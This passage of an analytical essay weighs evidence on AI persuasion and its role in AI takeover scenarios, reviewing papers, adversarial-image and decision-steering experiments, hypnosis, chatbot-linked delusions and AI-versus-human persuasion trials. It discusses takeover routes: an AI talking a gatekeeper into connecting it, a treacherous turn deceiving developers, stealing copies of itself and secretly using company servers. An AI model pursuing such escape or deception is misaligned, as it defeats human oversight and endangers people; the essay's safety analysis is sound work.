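Kokotajlo's *Persuasion Tools* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020) describes a path to disaster that doesn't require an AI to have goals of its own. In this scenario, campaigns, companies and governments use better persuasion tools to keep their supporters loyal and win new ones, and the biggest groups gain most because they have the most money and data. The result is fewer, more powerful ideologies and a society that is worse at noticing and solving its problems, including the dangers of AI. This could also make war and revolution more likely.

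Some of his tools already exist in a weak form, such as news feeds that choose what people see, software that tests which messages work, and chatbots. Another tool is a "coach" that reads the user's conversations with someone and suggests what to say next. The last and most extreme item on his list, and the nearest to mind-hacking, is an input that makes its target switch sides in a conflict. He presumes that this would work only on other AIs, because an attacker can steal a copy of an AI and experiment on it.

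Kokotajlo expects tools for persuading people to improve slowly and modestly, with better defences partly offsetting the gains. He argues that even so, a coach that makes requests 30% more likely to succeed "is a big deal". It would matter a lot to a lobbyist who makes thousands of requests a year, but not to someone who makes only one. Small gains can also compound. If a message spreads 10% better each time people pass it on, by the 25th step it reaches about 11 times as many new people as it otherwise would. Kokotajlo gives a 5% probability that this problem is more important than AI alignment.

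*Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), by the AI researcher Beth Barnes, defines more precisely how persuasive the AI would have to be. Under its definition of "highly competent persuasion", someone who talks to a charismatic AI for as long as they like has about a 50% chance of coming away trusting it more than any other source, at least for the next few days. The person knows that the AI may lie and can fake videos. A few days can be enough, because the person will go back to the AI for more information before the effect wears off.

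Her two examples of "moderately competent persuasion" also succeed about half the time, but they work through a long relationship with the person. One is a companion that, after some months, affects a person's opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. The other is an assistant that people trust more than their friends on questions they can't check, and allow to filter their news. Barnes gave estimates that she called "very made-up numbers": a 15% chance that highly competent persuasion would be technically possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, and a 30% chance for each of the moderate kinds.

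Even her highest level is well below the strong claim, since it fails half the time and changes only whom people trust. Barnes still thinks it could do lasting damage. To protect themselves and their children from manipulation by the other side's AI, people would limit themselves to sources that share their ideology. Society could split into groups that can't cooperate, or a government could use AI companions and tutors to make its rule permanent. Her most pessimistic scenario mentions people being hacked by a short video, but only as a "maybe". *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* points out that an AI that found adults too difficult could concentrate on children, as religions have done. An AI would hardly need superhuman skill to persuade a child it tutored every day for ten years.

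*Artificial Influence* (2023), by Burtell and Woodside, adds that speed could matter as much as skill. Ideas normally spread when people who accept them persuade others, but an AI that can talk to millions of people at once could change opinion faster than political institutions can respond.

These arguments need only the weak claim, and perhaps not even that, because an AI as persuasive as a good canvasser could talk to far more people at far lower cost. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI is already more persuasive than humans in text conversation. But that may matter little where humans persuade almost no one. Suppose a candidate trails by 49% to 51%. To draw level, the candidate has to win over about 1 in 50 of the opponent's voters. Kalla and Broockman's best guess was that campaign contact late in a general election persuades about 1 in 800, so the AI would have to be roughly 16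 times as effective, even if it reached every one of those voters.

The step from more persuasion to worse public reasoning is also doubtful. Kokotajlo's evidence that reasoning has already got worse is mainly his own impression of the previous decade. Barnes thinks most past worries of this kind were mistaken, and that social media probably doesn't increase polarisation. She rates the threat from persuasion at perhaps a tenth of the threat from standard alignment failure.

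### Hacking, money and weapons

Karnofsky argues that AIs no more capable than skilled humans could defeat humanity if enough of them worked together. He assumes that developers create an AI that can do any job a person can do remotely. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so he estimates that the machines used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year. That many copies would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population. They could break into computer systems, develop weapons, and earn money to run more copies.

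His AIs could recruit human allies to get property that is safe from shutdown, but they might also break into a company's servers and use the machines for themselves while appearing to still work for the company. Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, likewise gets much of its power by stealing a copy of itself and gaining access to biological laboratories. These arguments would lose very little if the strong claim were completely false.

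The takeover routes that don't depend on persuasion have other weaknesses. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a response to Karnofsky, objects that his scenario of hundreds of millions of AIs seems to leave out the likely geopolitics and general messiness of the world. Kraus argues that AI companies and laboratories could tighten their security, and that by then there might be billions of other AIs, some of which could help to stop a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that we wouldn't know how to keep those AIs on our side. None of this disagreement is about persuasion, so someone who worries about these routes should spend money on computer security before training people to resist clever arguments.

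The table sets out how much persuasion each argument needs. It leaves out how likely each argument's other steps are.

| Argument | Where persuasion enters | What it needs | If only the weak claim holds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confined AI and one gatekeeper | She agrees to connect the machine | Almost anyone, to something they firmly refuse; close to the strong claim | Confinement sometimes fails, but rules such as two-person approval help greatly |
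| Human judges of an AI's arguments | The judge decides whether to approve | The strong claim, if verdicts are to be worthless | Verdicts are less reliable but still useful |
| Treacherous turn | Developers believe the AI is safe | Almost anyone, on a question where they already lean the AI's way | Nearly all of the argument |
| Bostrom's social manipulation superpower | The AI wins support or escapes during its secret preparation | Nearly the strong claim if this is its only superpower; much less if it has all six | The plan has to rely more on hacking, money and technology |
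| Recruiting helpers | Some of the people it approaches agree to help | Only some people, to almost anything; less if they don't know what they are doing | Nearly all of the argument, if the AI can reach many people |
| Advice to leaders | A leader acts on a false claim | Almost anyone who relies on the AI, to some things | Nearly all of the argument |
| People using persuasive AI, and the decay of public reasoning | Many people shift their views or whom they trust | Many people, to some things; the weak claim or less | Most of the argument, if the advantage is large enough to matter |
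| Hacking, money or weapons | Possibly nowhere; human allies are optional | No particular level of persuasion | Nearly all of the argument |

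## Whether human minds can be exploited like software

A single gatekeeper is a hopeless defence only if a superintelligence can find words that make nearly any engineer do something she has firmly decided not to do. Yudkowsky expects this because he thinks a brain, like a computer, has flaws that an attacker can search for. The strong claim depends most on this comparison, and experiments on people can test parts of the comparison.

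### What the comparison requires

A hacker who takes over a phone by sending it a message relies on three facts. Some message makes the phone run the hacker's program, the hacker can work out what that message is, and the phone will accept it. If people are like phones in this respect, the same has to be true of words:

- Existence: some input would make this person do the chosen thing.
- Discovery: the AI can find that input without trying candidates on this person's own brain.
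- Delivery: the AI can get the input to the person in ordinary conversation.

The easiest claim to grant is that an exploit exists, in the loose sense that if an engineer is physically able to plug in a cable, some state of her brain would make her do it. But a sequence of sentences might not be able to produce that state. Neuroscientists have triggered and suppressed seizures in rats by activating particular neurons, but they first had to make the neurons sensitive to light and then shine light on the exposed brain. No conversation gives that kind of access. A seizure is also a breakdown, which is probably much easier to cause than a purposeful action.

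Finding an exploit is harder, because the AI can't practise on a copy of the engineer. It needs a stand-in similar enough to her that whatever works on the stand-in also works on her. Such stand-ins exist for human vision.

### Images that mislead both networks and people

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a program make a mistake. For example, small changes to the pixels in a photo of a school bus can make an image-recognition network classify it as an ostrich. Calculating the changes usually requires access to the network's internals, and nobody has that kind of access to a brain. However, images designed to fool one network often fool others, so researchers wondered whether they would also fool people.

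Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered photos to fool ten image-recognition networks at once, each with an added layer that blurred images roughly as the eye does. They showed the photos to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each, and asked them to choose between two answers, such as cat and dog. People made more mistakes when the researchers had altered the photo towards the wrong answer than when they had added the same alteration upside down, so poorer image quality alone doesn't explain the result. When neither answer was right, such as when the photo showed an aeroplane, people chose the answer the alteration favoured more than half the time. But typical images from the experiment didn't fool people who could look for as long as they liked.

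*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what appears to be the same experiment and puts the increase in mistakes at 4 to 9 percentage points. It also reports three experiments with no time limit, each with nearly 400 people. Participants looked at two altered versions of one photo and picked, say, the more cat-like, even if both showed an omelette. They picked the version the networks favoured about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. With the smallest alterations, which changed each colour value by at most 2 levels out of 255, people in one experiment picked the favoured version on 52% of trials, where chance is 50%. A network that the researchers hadn't used to make the images picked it on 85.3%.

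The participants had to answer a question with no right answer, and the alteration changed a few of their guesses without making them see cats in the omelettes. A two-point shift could matter to someone who shows altered pictures to millions of people, but it is nearly useless to an AI that has to persuade one gatekeeper.

Some of the agreement between people and networks may not reflect a shared weakness. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) found that people agreed only weakly with networks about adversarial images, and seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. Agreement fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for details such as the choice of images and answer options. Veerabadran and colleagues' design avoids much of this problem because both pictures in a pair came from the same photo. In one of their experiments,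 people chose differently from the same pair depending on which animal or object the question named, so they weren't just picking the more distorted picture.

The effects can be much larger, though. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered pictures using networks trained to resist adversarial examples. Changes that fool these networks tend to look more meaningful to people than changes that fool ordinary networks. Online participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine animal categories. About 90% of their answers no longer matched the original picture. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. The method worked nearly as well on arbitrary photos from the internet, and showing pictures for up to 0.8 seconds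 made little difference to how often they misled people. The alterations were larger than Veerabadran and colleagues', averaging roughly 20 levels out of 255 per colour value, but still much smaller than the difference between two typical photos.

This is the best evidence that a fairly small, calculated input can have a large, chosen effect on a human mind. It also satisfies the discovery requirement, since the researchers had no access to anyone's brain. But the effect concerned only what a picture appeared to show. Someone who answers "dog" gives up nothing and has no prior commitment to answering "frog". People also probably recognise animals in much the same way, so one stand-in can represent everyone, but their reasons for refusing to connect a cable vary far more.

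The method also doesn't carry over easily to text. Each of Gaziv and colleagues' pictures consisted of 150,528 numbers, and a program can change all of them slightly without making the picture look obviously fake. Text can't be altered this subtly, because changing even one word produces a different sentence, which the engineer then reads. An AI that can show her images has more options. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that someone might alter a politician's photo to make the politician look more or less trustworthy, but neither they nor Veerabadran and colleagues tested this.

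### Steering people's choices

Influencing people's decisions is closer to what the strong claim describes than influencing their perception. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built programs that steered people's choices in three simple games. They first trained a small neural network to imitate people who had played each game normally. They then trained a second program, the adversary, against this imitation player before testing it on real people.

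In one game, people repeatedly chose between a left and a right square, and saw a smiling face if their choice had earned a reward. Before each turn, the adversary decided which squares would carry a reward. Its goal was to get people to choose one particular square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. The 157 participants chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that might be expected from equal rewards. The adversary typically rewarded the target square until a player had settled on it, then used up the other square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to choose it.

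In another game, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol, but not when they saw a rare one. The adversary raised the average number of mistakes over 350 turns from 9.5 to 11.7 by changing only the order of the symbols. It received no feedback about how the person was playing.

The last game was about trust. In each of ten rounds, a participant received 20 units of money and decided how much to send to the adversary. The researchers tripled this amount, and the adversary chose how much to repay. An adversary trained to make as much money as possible repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments and kept everything in the final round. It earned significantly more than a player that repaid at random. A second adversary, trained to make the two players' earnings equal, narrowed the gap between them, so the same method can also serve a benign purpose.

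The discovery requirement holds here too, because the adversaries had learned from other people's games. The imitation player had at most ten units, so useful steering didn't require anything like a simulated brain. However, the adversary had to train against the right kind of player. In simulations of the squares game against the human imitation, an adversary trained on that imitation produced the target choice 76% of the time, compared with 58% for one trained against a standard learning algorithm.

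These results are still a long way from mind-hacking. Players had no reason to prefer either square except the rewards they saw, all of which the adversary controlled. Choosing a square that keeps giving rewards is sensible. Like the AI that decided what the politician read about her aide, the adversary controlled information, and its success shows how much that control can achieve. It doesn't show that players would have chosen the target square if doing so had meant losing their jobs.

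In research closer to conversation, another team modelled how people combine an AI's recommendation with its explanation, then altered the explanations to push people towards decisions the team had chosen. This worked, and people often didn't notice anything odd. But they were already consulting the AI about a decision they had to make, and weren't holding to a firm refusal.

### What hypnosis can and can't do

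If words could override a person's will, we might expect to see it in hypnosis. In 1965, the psychologists Martin Orne and Frederick Evans told hypnotised volunteers to pick up a venomous snake, take a coin out of acid with their fingers, and throw the acid at an assistant. Hidden precautions kept everyone safe. Five out of six volunteers tried to do all three, but so did all six people who had been asked to pretend to be hypnotised. Participants later explained that they had assumed an experiment wouldn't let anyone get hurt.

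People may do alarming things under hypnosis, but that doesn't show that hypnosis made them act against their values. The usual view is that hypnosis can't make people do just anything, and that it works best on suggestible people who are ready to cooperate. Some doubt that it is a distinct state, and think that people are going along with what the hypnotist expects. The evidence can't settle the matter completely, because researchers can't ethically ask anyone to commit a real crime. But hypnotists have long looked for this kind of control, and they haven't found anything close to the full control that a root password gives over a computer.

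The experiment does suggest an easier way to influence the engineer. The volunteers had every reason to think the liquid was acid, but they threw it because they trusted that somebody had made it safe. An AI may not have to overcome the engineer's values if it can convince her that the cable leads to an isolated test network. This would be ordinary deception, which she could defeat by checking where the cable goes.

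### Delusions among chatbot users

In 2025, doctors and journalists began to describe people whose delusions had appeared or grown during long conversations with chatbots. Some came to believe that the chatbot was conscious, or that they had made a world-changing discovery with its help. Chatbots tend to agree with their users and will continue on a subject for as long as the user does, so they plausibly make such delusions worse.

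It is hard to say how common this is. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be about 560,000 people. But the estimate counts signs of illness whatever their cause. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1 person in 300 has schizophrenia, a rate nearly five times as high. So we should expect many users to show such signs even if chatbots have never made anyone ill.

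The psychiatrist Søren Østergaard and colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found 38 whose chatbot use might have harmed them. Delusions were the most common problem. The count of 38 is probably too low, since doctors don't routinely ask patients about chatbots or record the answers. Because the search covered only psychiatric patients, it can't show how often chatbot use harms healthy people.

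A few cases involve people with no history of psychosis. In one, described by the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and colleagues, a 26-year-old woman came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. But she was taking stimulants for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and had gone without sleep. Either of these can contribute to psychosis, so her case doesn't show what effect the chatbot would have had on its own.

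None of this evidence establishes causation. People who are becoming manic often sleep less and write more, so heavy chatbot use could be an early symptom of the illness. A chatbot could also change what someone has delusions about without making them more ill, as radio and television did. Researchers could learn more by following similar people who use chatbots heavily or hardly at all, and comparing how many in each group become ill. Most likely, chatbots make some vulnerable people worse and only appear in the delusions of others.

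*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* treats such cases as evidence that an AI could persuade some people to do almost anything. They do suggest that conversation can contribute to extreme behaviour in a small number of people. But an AI that could persuade people to do almost anything could choose what they did, and there is little sign that these chatbots chose what their users did. Usually the user brings up the idea, and the chatbot agrees and elaborates. A man who quits his job to work on his own theory of physics might be as unwilling as anyone else to break into a laboratory.

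A misaligned AI could try to steer such a person towards its own goals, and cult leaders have sometimes managed this with their followers. For now, the cases support the weaker claim that some people will do some extreme things that fit what they already hope or fear. People this ill would also be hard for an AI to use as helpers, because their families and employers tend to notice.

### Predicting and steering a brain

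Believers in the strong claim can reply that today's chatbots aren't trying to control anyone, and that a superintelligence would work from a detailed model of its target. There are three theoretical reasons to doubt that it could.

A brain may be chaotic, like the weather, so that tiny errors in measuring its state soon grow into large ones. If the errors doubled every second, an AI that measured the brain 1,000 times more precisely could predict only about 10 seconds further ahead, because 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000.

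Some things about a person are predictable despite chaos. We know that July in London will be warmer than January, even though nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day next July. Similarly, the engineer's colleagues can predict that she will come to work tomorrow and refuse to connect the machine. But these predictions are reliable because small disturbances don't change the outcome. If a passing remark could reverse her refusal, her colleagues couldn't predict it so well. An attacker may therefore struggle to find anything about her that is both easy to predict and easy to change.

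Another reason is the amount of computing needed to simulate a brain. Suppose a simulation updates each of 100 trillion connections 1,000 times a second, using one operation each time, for a total of 10¹⁷ operations per simulated second. Testing a million versions of a one-minute conversation would then take 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is about as much computing as developers have used to train some large language models. A superintelligence could perhaps do that much computing, so this requirement alone doesn't rule out the strong claim. If the simulation had to include individual molecules, though, it would need far more computing than would be feasible.

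The most serious limit is the narrow channel described earlier, since even a perfect simulator needs data on how this particular brain is wired. The engineer would have to type 10,000 words a day for more than four million years to convey one bit about each connection, and much of what she typed would repeat information the AI already had.

An AI can avoid all three problems by predicting behaviour instead of simulating a brain, as Dezfouli and colleagues' adversaries did. It would learn from many other people how someone like the engineer tends to respond, then adjust as she replies. Good salespeople do this, so it is clearly possible. But nothing suggests that this kind of model would let the AI find the exact sequence of words that overrides a firm refusal, if such a sequence exists.

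### Total control or a few more calories

Even if people have exploitable weaknesses, exploiting them might not achieve much. A forum post about "zero-days" in the brain claimed that governments can stop people from considering an idea by having ridiculous people promote it. (In computing, a zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker knows about it.) A critic replied that this trick has been available throughout human evolution, and that people are far more robust than software. The critic argued that a zero-day in an operating system can give an attacker total control of it, while a zero-day in a person is something like junk food, which might make you eat 5% more calories a day.

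The figure may be too low. In a 2019 trial by Kevin Hall and colleagues, people ate about 500 calories a day more when offered ultra-processed food than when offered unprocessed food. But the contrast would hold even if the figure were higher. Food companies have spent decades and enormous sums finding out what people can't resist, and their customers still decide for themselves where to work and whom to marry.

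Another commenter answered that most people's minds already belong, in effect, to a religion, a political party or a nation, and that known techniques can make people act against their own interests. There are also many levels of influence between 5% more calories and total control. This is a fair objection to the junk-food example, since some people do die for their country. But that kind of loyalty takes years of schooling, ceremony and pressure from friends to produce, and even then it doesn't let anyone choose what each citizen will do.

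A better reply is that small effects can build up when the persuader gets feedback. The adversary in the squares game worked over many turns, adjusting to what each player did, and an AI could do the same over months of conversation. The AI could also test approaches on millions of other people and keep whatever worked, without understanding why.

Whether this leads to control depends on how much of each effect lasts. As calculated earlier, to win over the person with a one in a million chance of agreeing, an AI has to multiply the odds by about 100 million. If each daily conversation raised the odds by 5% and nothing wore off, this would take about 380 conversations, or just over a year. If instead a tenth of the accumulated effect (measured on a logarithmic scale) wore off between conversations, the odds would never rise above about 1.6 times their starting value.

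Different kinds of influence probably fade at very different rates. The effect of canvassing in Ohio disappeared within months, while friendships and religious beliefs can last for decades. So an AI would do better to build a relationship with the engineer than to repeat its arguments. Her employer could prevent this by replacing her every few weeks, but each replacement would give the AI another person to try, and one of them might be much easier to persuade.

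## How large the measured advantage over humans is

Researchers have measured how much an AI persuades ordinary people in a single conversation, and in some experiments humans tried the same task. Nobody has tested whether an AI could wear down a gatekeeper over months of conversation.

### Rough parity until 2025

As late as 2025, the combined evidence suggested that AI was about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared language models with human persuaders. The average difference was 0.02 on Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two groups by how much individuals vary. If individual opinions typically vary by 25 points on a 100-point scale, 0.02 is half a point. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.09, so neither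 AI nor humans had a clear advantage.

Hölbling and colleagues found parity on average, but the results varied, and roughly three quarters of the variation came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. Five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven tested a single written message instead of a conversation. When Hölbling and colleagues analyzed several features of the studies together, AI seemed to do better in conversation, though they warn that twelve results are too few for such an analysis to be reliable. In one of the conversational studies, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 was given some demographic facts about its opponent and was more persuasive than the human debater in 64.4% of the debates where the two didn't do equally well.

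### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether AI could weaken beliefs that many psychologists expected to resist any evidence. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons for three rounds, which took about eight minutes, while a control group chatted with the AI about something unrelated. All participants knew they were talking to an AI. Belief fell by about 20% and hadn't recovered two months later.

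In the original analysis, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. The exact figures are now in doubt. In the journal *Science*'s *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the paper and the published analysis had applied the screening criteria inconsistently. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the researchers say a reanalysis supports their findings. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026 cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and their summary still reports a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months.

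After the 20% fall in belief, most people still thought their theory was probably true. In the original analysis, 27% of those who argued with the AI ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect was smaller when the theory mattered more to the believer. Among people who gave their theory the highest importance rating, belief fell by about 6 points more than in the control group, with a confidence interval from just above 0 to 11.

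These experiments are evidence against the idea that some beliefs can't be changed by argument. They can't show that AI is better than people at changing such beliefs, because no human persuader took part. A patient human expert with the same facts might have done as well.

### How the contest with experts worked

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments comparing AI with the best human persuaders they could recruit. The experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 targets. The researchers preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting the data so that they couldn't quietly choose whichever analysis gave the most striking result.

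The first three experiments were about political opinions. Each target rated a statement about British policy on a scale from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with a persuader who argued for the statement, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Each of the ten statements included a drawback. One was that the UK should keep the monarchy even though it costs taxpayers money, and another was that the UK should raise the state pension age even if more people in demanding jobs have to work into their late 60s.

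A website randomly assigned each target to talk with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, in the control group, ChatGPT-4o about a neutral subject. It didn't reveal whether the partner was human. The researchers needed the control group because people often give slightly different answers when they rate the same statement twice. An effect of 5 points means that agreement among a persuader's targets was 5 points higher at the end, on average, than it would have been after a neutral chat.

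The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The researchers instructed them to rely on information, which earlier work had found to be the most effective strategy for changing attitudes.

The human persuaders ranged from random laypeople to world debating champions, and most had strong financial incentives. The four best performers in each group except the random laypeople won prizes of £250 to £1,000. The selected laypeople and the debaters also earned £15 per conversation multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI, so someone half as persuasive as the AI would get £7.50.

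| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random laypeople: 132 people from a survey site | £12 an hour, and £10 extra for the top tenth; no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople: the best 87 from a four-round tournament that 1,154 people entered | £24 an hour; four days' notice and about three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
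| Professional canvassers: 19 people from a fundraising firm, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | £140 an hour; a week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters: 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions | £30 an hour; three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research, and a vote on which issues to use | 8.3 | 4.6 |
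| Coached debaters: 43 of the same debaters | As before, plus about eight hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The confidence intervals for the leads extend about 1.5 points either way, so the lead over the elite debaters was probably between 3.1 and 6.1 points. The AI was ahead on all ten statements. The researchers also divided the targets into 49 groups by traits such as age, politics and personality, and the AI was significantly ahead in 46 of them.

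Some targets left before giving a final rating, and in the first two experiments fewer left when their partner was an AI. This could bias the comparison if the people who left were unusually hard to persuade. But the AI still had a lead when the researchers recalculated it under pessimistic assumptions about the missing ratings.

### Whether any individual human beat the AI

One of the 56 debaters could have been better than the AI even though their average was lower, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each persuader in the first two experiments. This gave 318 estimates for 275 people, because 43 debaters took part twice. The highest estimate, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's average in those experiments.

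That method pulls each person's estimate towards their group's average, because luck can make someone with only about 20 conversations look much better or worse than they are. Without this adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than the AI's by a conventional test. If every human had been exactly as good as the AI, luck alone would have produced about 16. So there is no sign that anyone in the experiments was reliably better than the AI, although 20 conversations are too few to measure any one person precisely.

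Human debaters with years of training and hours of research moved people only 3.6 points further than members of the public who had prepared nothing. The AI moved people about 13 points, so the humans had not reached the limit of what the audience would accept. Without the AI result, the small difference between the human groups would look like good evidence for the low-ceiling view, because it suggests that skill makes little difference once a persuader is competent.

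This comparison was with individual humans who weren't matched to their targets, so it doesn't show that the AI would beat the human best suited to each target, such as a former soldier talking to soldiers. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that they didn't test salespeople, negotiators or politicians, and that every persuader was a stranger to their target. A friend or a family doctor might be much more persuasive.

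### Why the AI was ahead

The most obvious difference was speed. In the first experiment, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI replied with 294 words almost at once. Hackenburg and colleagues tried to close this gap both by helping the humans and by slowing the AI.

The coaching tool let debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their own conversations had moved the target, and what the AI would have said at any point in it. They came back writing longer messages and making about 54% more fact-checkable claims. But their effect rose by only 1.0 point, and the confidence interval ran from −0.5 to 2.5, so this could easily be chance. Measured against the AI in the same experiment each time, the gap shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 4.6 in the table comes from pooling the three experiments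 on opinions.)

Slowing the AI had a much larger effect. When it had to wait about as long as a debater before replying and keep to about 50 words, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Its whole measured advantage over them therefore came from being able to write more.

The researchers think this matters because more text can hold more facts. The AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. This measure, called claim density, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across the groups of humans and AIs. Once the researchers adjusted for it, the remaining difference between AI and humans was too small to distinguish from zero. Targets' ratings of their partners also fit this explanation. Slowing the AI lowered ratings of how strong its arguments were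 and how much targets had learned by about 12 points each, but it lowered ratings of how well the AI understood them by only about 7 points, and targets found the slowed AI more human.

This is good evidence that quantity matters, but weaker evidence that facts are the reason. The 89% comes from comparing the averages of a few groups, and anything else that increased with the number of claims, such as message length, would fit about as well. The restrictions also changed speed and length together, and a target who waits a minute and a half for a two-sentence reply may lose interest regardless of its content.

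The coached debaters' 54% increase amounted to about 1.6 extra claims, which implies that they went from about three claims per conversation to fewer than five. The slowed AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. The debaters seem to have been more persuasive per claim, so something besides the number of facts was helping them.

Parts of the experiment's design also put the humans at a disadvantage. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to stop them from using AI-written text, and the humans couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. A campaign worker with a file of prepared paragraphs could send facts much faster. Typed conversation was also unfamiliar to the canvassers, who had mostly worked by talking to people. An AI can't usefully talk much faster than a person, so its lead might be smaller in speech, but experiments on typed conversation can't show whether it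 is.

The psychologist Tom Stafford, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, finds the result reassuring. He argues that if AI persuades people by giving them facts, then people are responding reasonably and the AI isn't using "sinister magic". This is a fair objection to citing the experiments as an early form of mind-hacking. But fact-checkable claims can be false, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less accurate. Someone who changes their mind after hearing 37 claims they have no time to check is being reasonable only if most of the claims are true.

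### Giving away money

The fourth experiment used real money, because people can move a slider without meaning much by it. Each target received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, decided how much of it to give to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm whose team had raised £824,297 for the same charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. They again earned £140 an hour. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, the most persuasive model in the earlier experiments, and it was told to explain what a donation would concretely achieve.

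Targets who talked to the AI gave more of their bonus than those who talked to a canvasser. The difference was 10.8 percentage points (about 11p each) in the first version of the paper and 14.7 points (about 15p) in the revised version. This is more impressive than another shift in opinion because it is a change in behaviour, and because the canvassers were raising money for a cause they knew well.

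The amounts were tiny, though, and the targets in the experiment were giving away part of a bonus they had only just received. The firm's real donors had given an average of about £36.50 each from their own money. An AI that is better at getting people to give tiny amounts may or may not be better at getting them to give £36.50. The AI was also encouraging something most people already approve of, giving to a children's charity.

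### What remained months later

The researchers contacted the targets again in September 2026, typically about ten months after the conversations in the first two experiments and about five months after those in the third. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of the original. The human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially. Targets from the donation experiment, typically contacted after four and a half months, received a new £1 bonus to share with the charity, and their earlier conversation no longer had any detectable effect on what they gave.

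If the effect on opinions shrank by the same proportion every month, it halved roughly every two to four months. The real pattern could be different, since the researchers measured opinions only at the start and the end. For example, most of the effect might have vanished in the first week, leaving a small part that lasts for years. The follow-up also wasn't preregistered, and the people who answered it may not be typical of all the participants.

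In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, Costello and colleagues found no fading after two months. At the slower of those two rates, about a third of the effect would have gone by then. People may drift back to the views around them on immigration and pensions because they keep hearing about these issues from the news and their friends, while few people hear fresh arguments for an old conspiracy theory. It could also matter that Costello and colleagues' AI answered the believer's own evidence, because someone who has lost their main reason for a belief needs to find another to get it back.

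The experiments can't show whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect, which is the important question for anyone who wants lasting influence.

### How to read an average of 14 points

The AI's average effect was 12.9 points across the three experiments on opinions and about 14 in the first two. These averages could come from small shifts in nearly everyone or large shifts in a few people.

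Among targets who opposed the statement at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans. The AI therefore had a noticeable effect on a large share of these targets, and its effect didn't depend on a few dramatic conversions. But a move from 45 to 55 on the scale counts as changing sides just as a move from 5 to 95 does, and the smaller move is much easier to produce.

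Part of the 48% is also due to chance, because some people near the midpoint will give a different answer the second time even if nobody tries to persuade them. The difference between the groups is more informative, since chance affects them all in the same way. It implies the AI won over an extra 14 to 24 opponents in every 100.

The lead was largest among people who disagreed. The AI was 8.7 points ahead of the humans among targets at about the 25th percentile of initial support, and 3.7 points ahead among those at about the 75th. This is probably partly because someone who already rates a statement 85 out of 100 can't move much higher. Even so, the result counts against the idea that AI persuades only people who were about to agree anyway.

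These figures can be converted to odds, as in the earlier calculation about people who firmly refuse. The odds that an opponent ended up in support were about 0.92 to 1 with the AI and between 0.32 and 0.52 to 1 with humans, so the AI multiplied the odds by about two or three. If, for illustration, the same multiplier applied to an engineer who would give in to a skilled human 2% of the time, the AI would succeed about 4% to 6% of the time. That would be a serious worry for a company with many gatekeepers, but it is far below the near-certainty that the strong claim requires.

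### What nobody asked the targets to do

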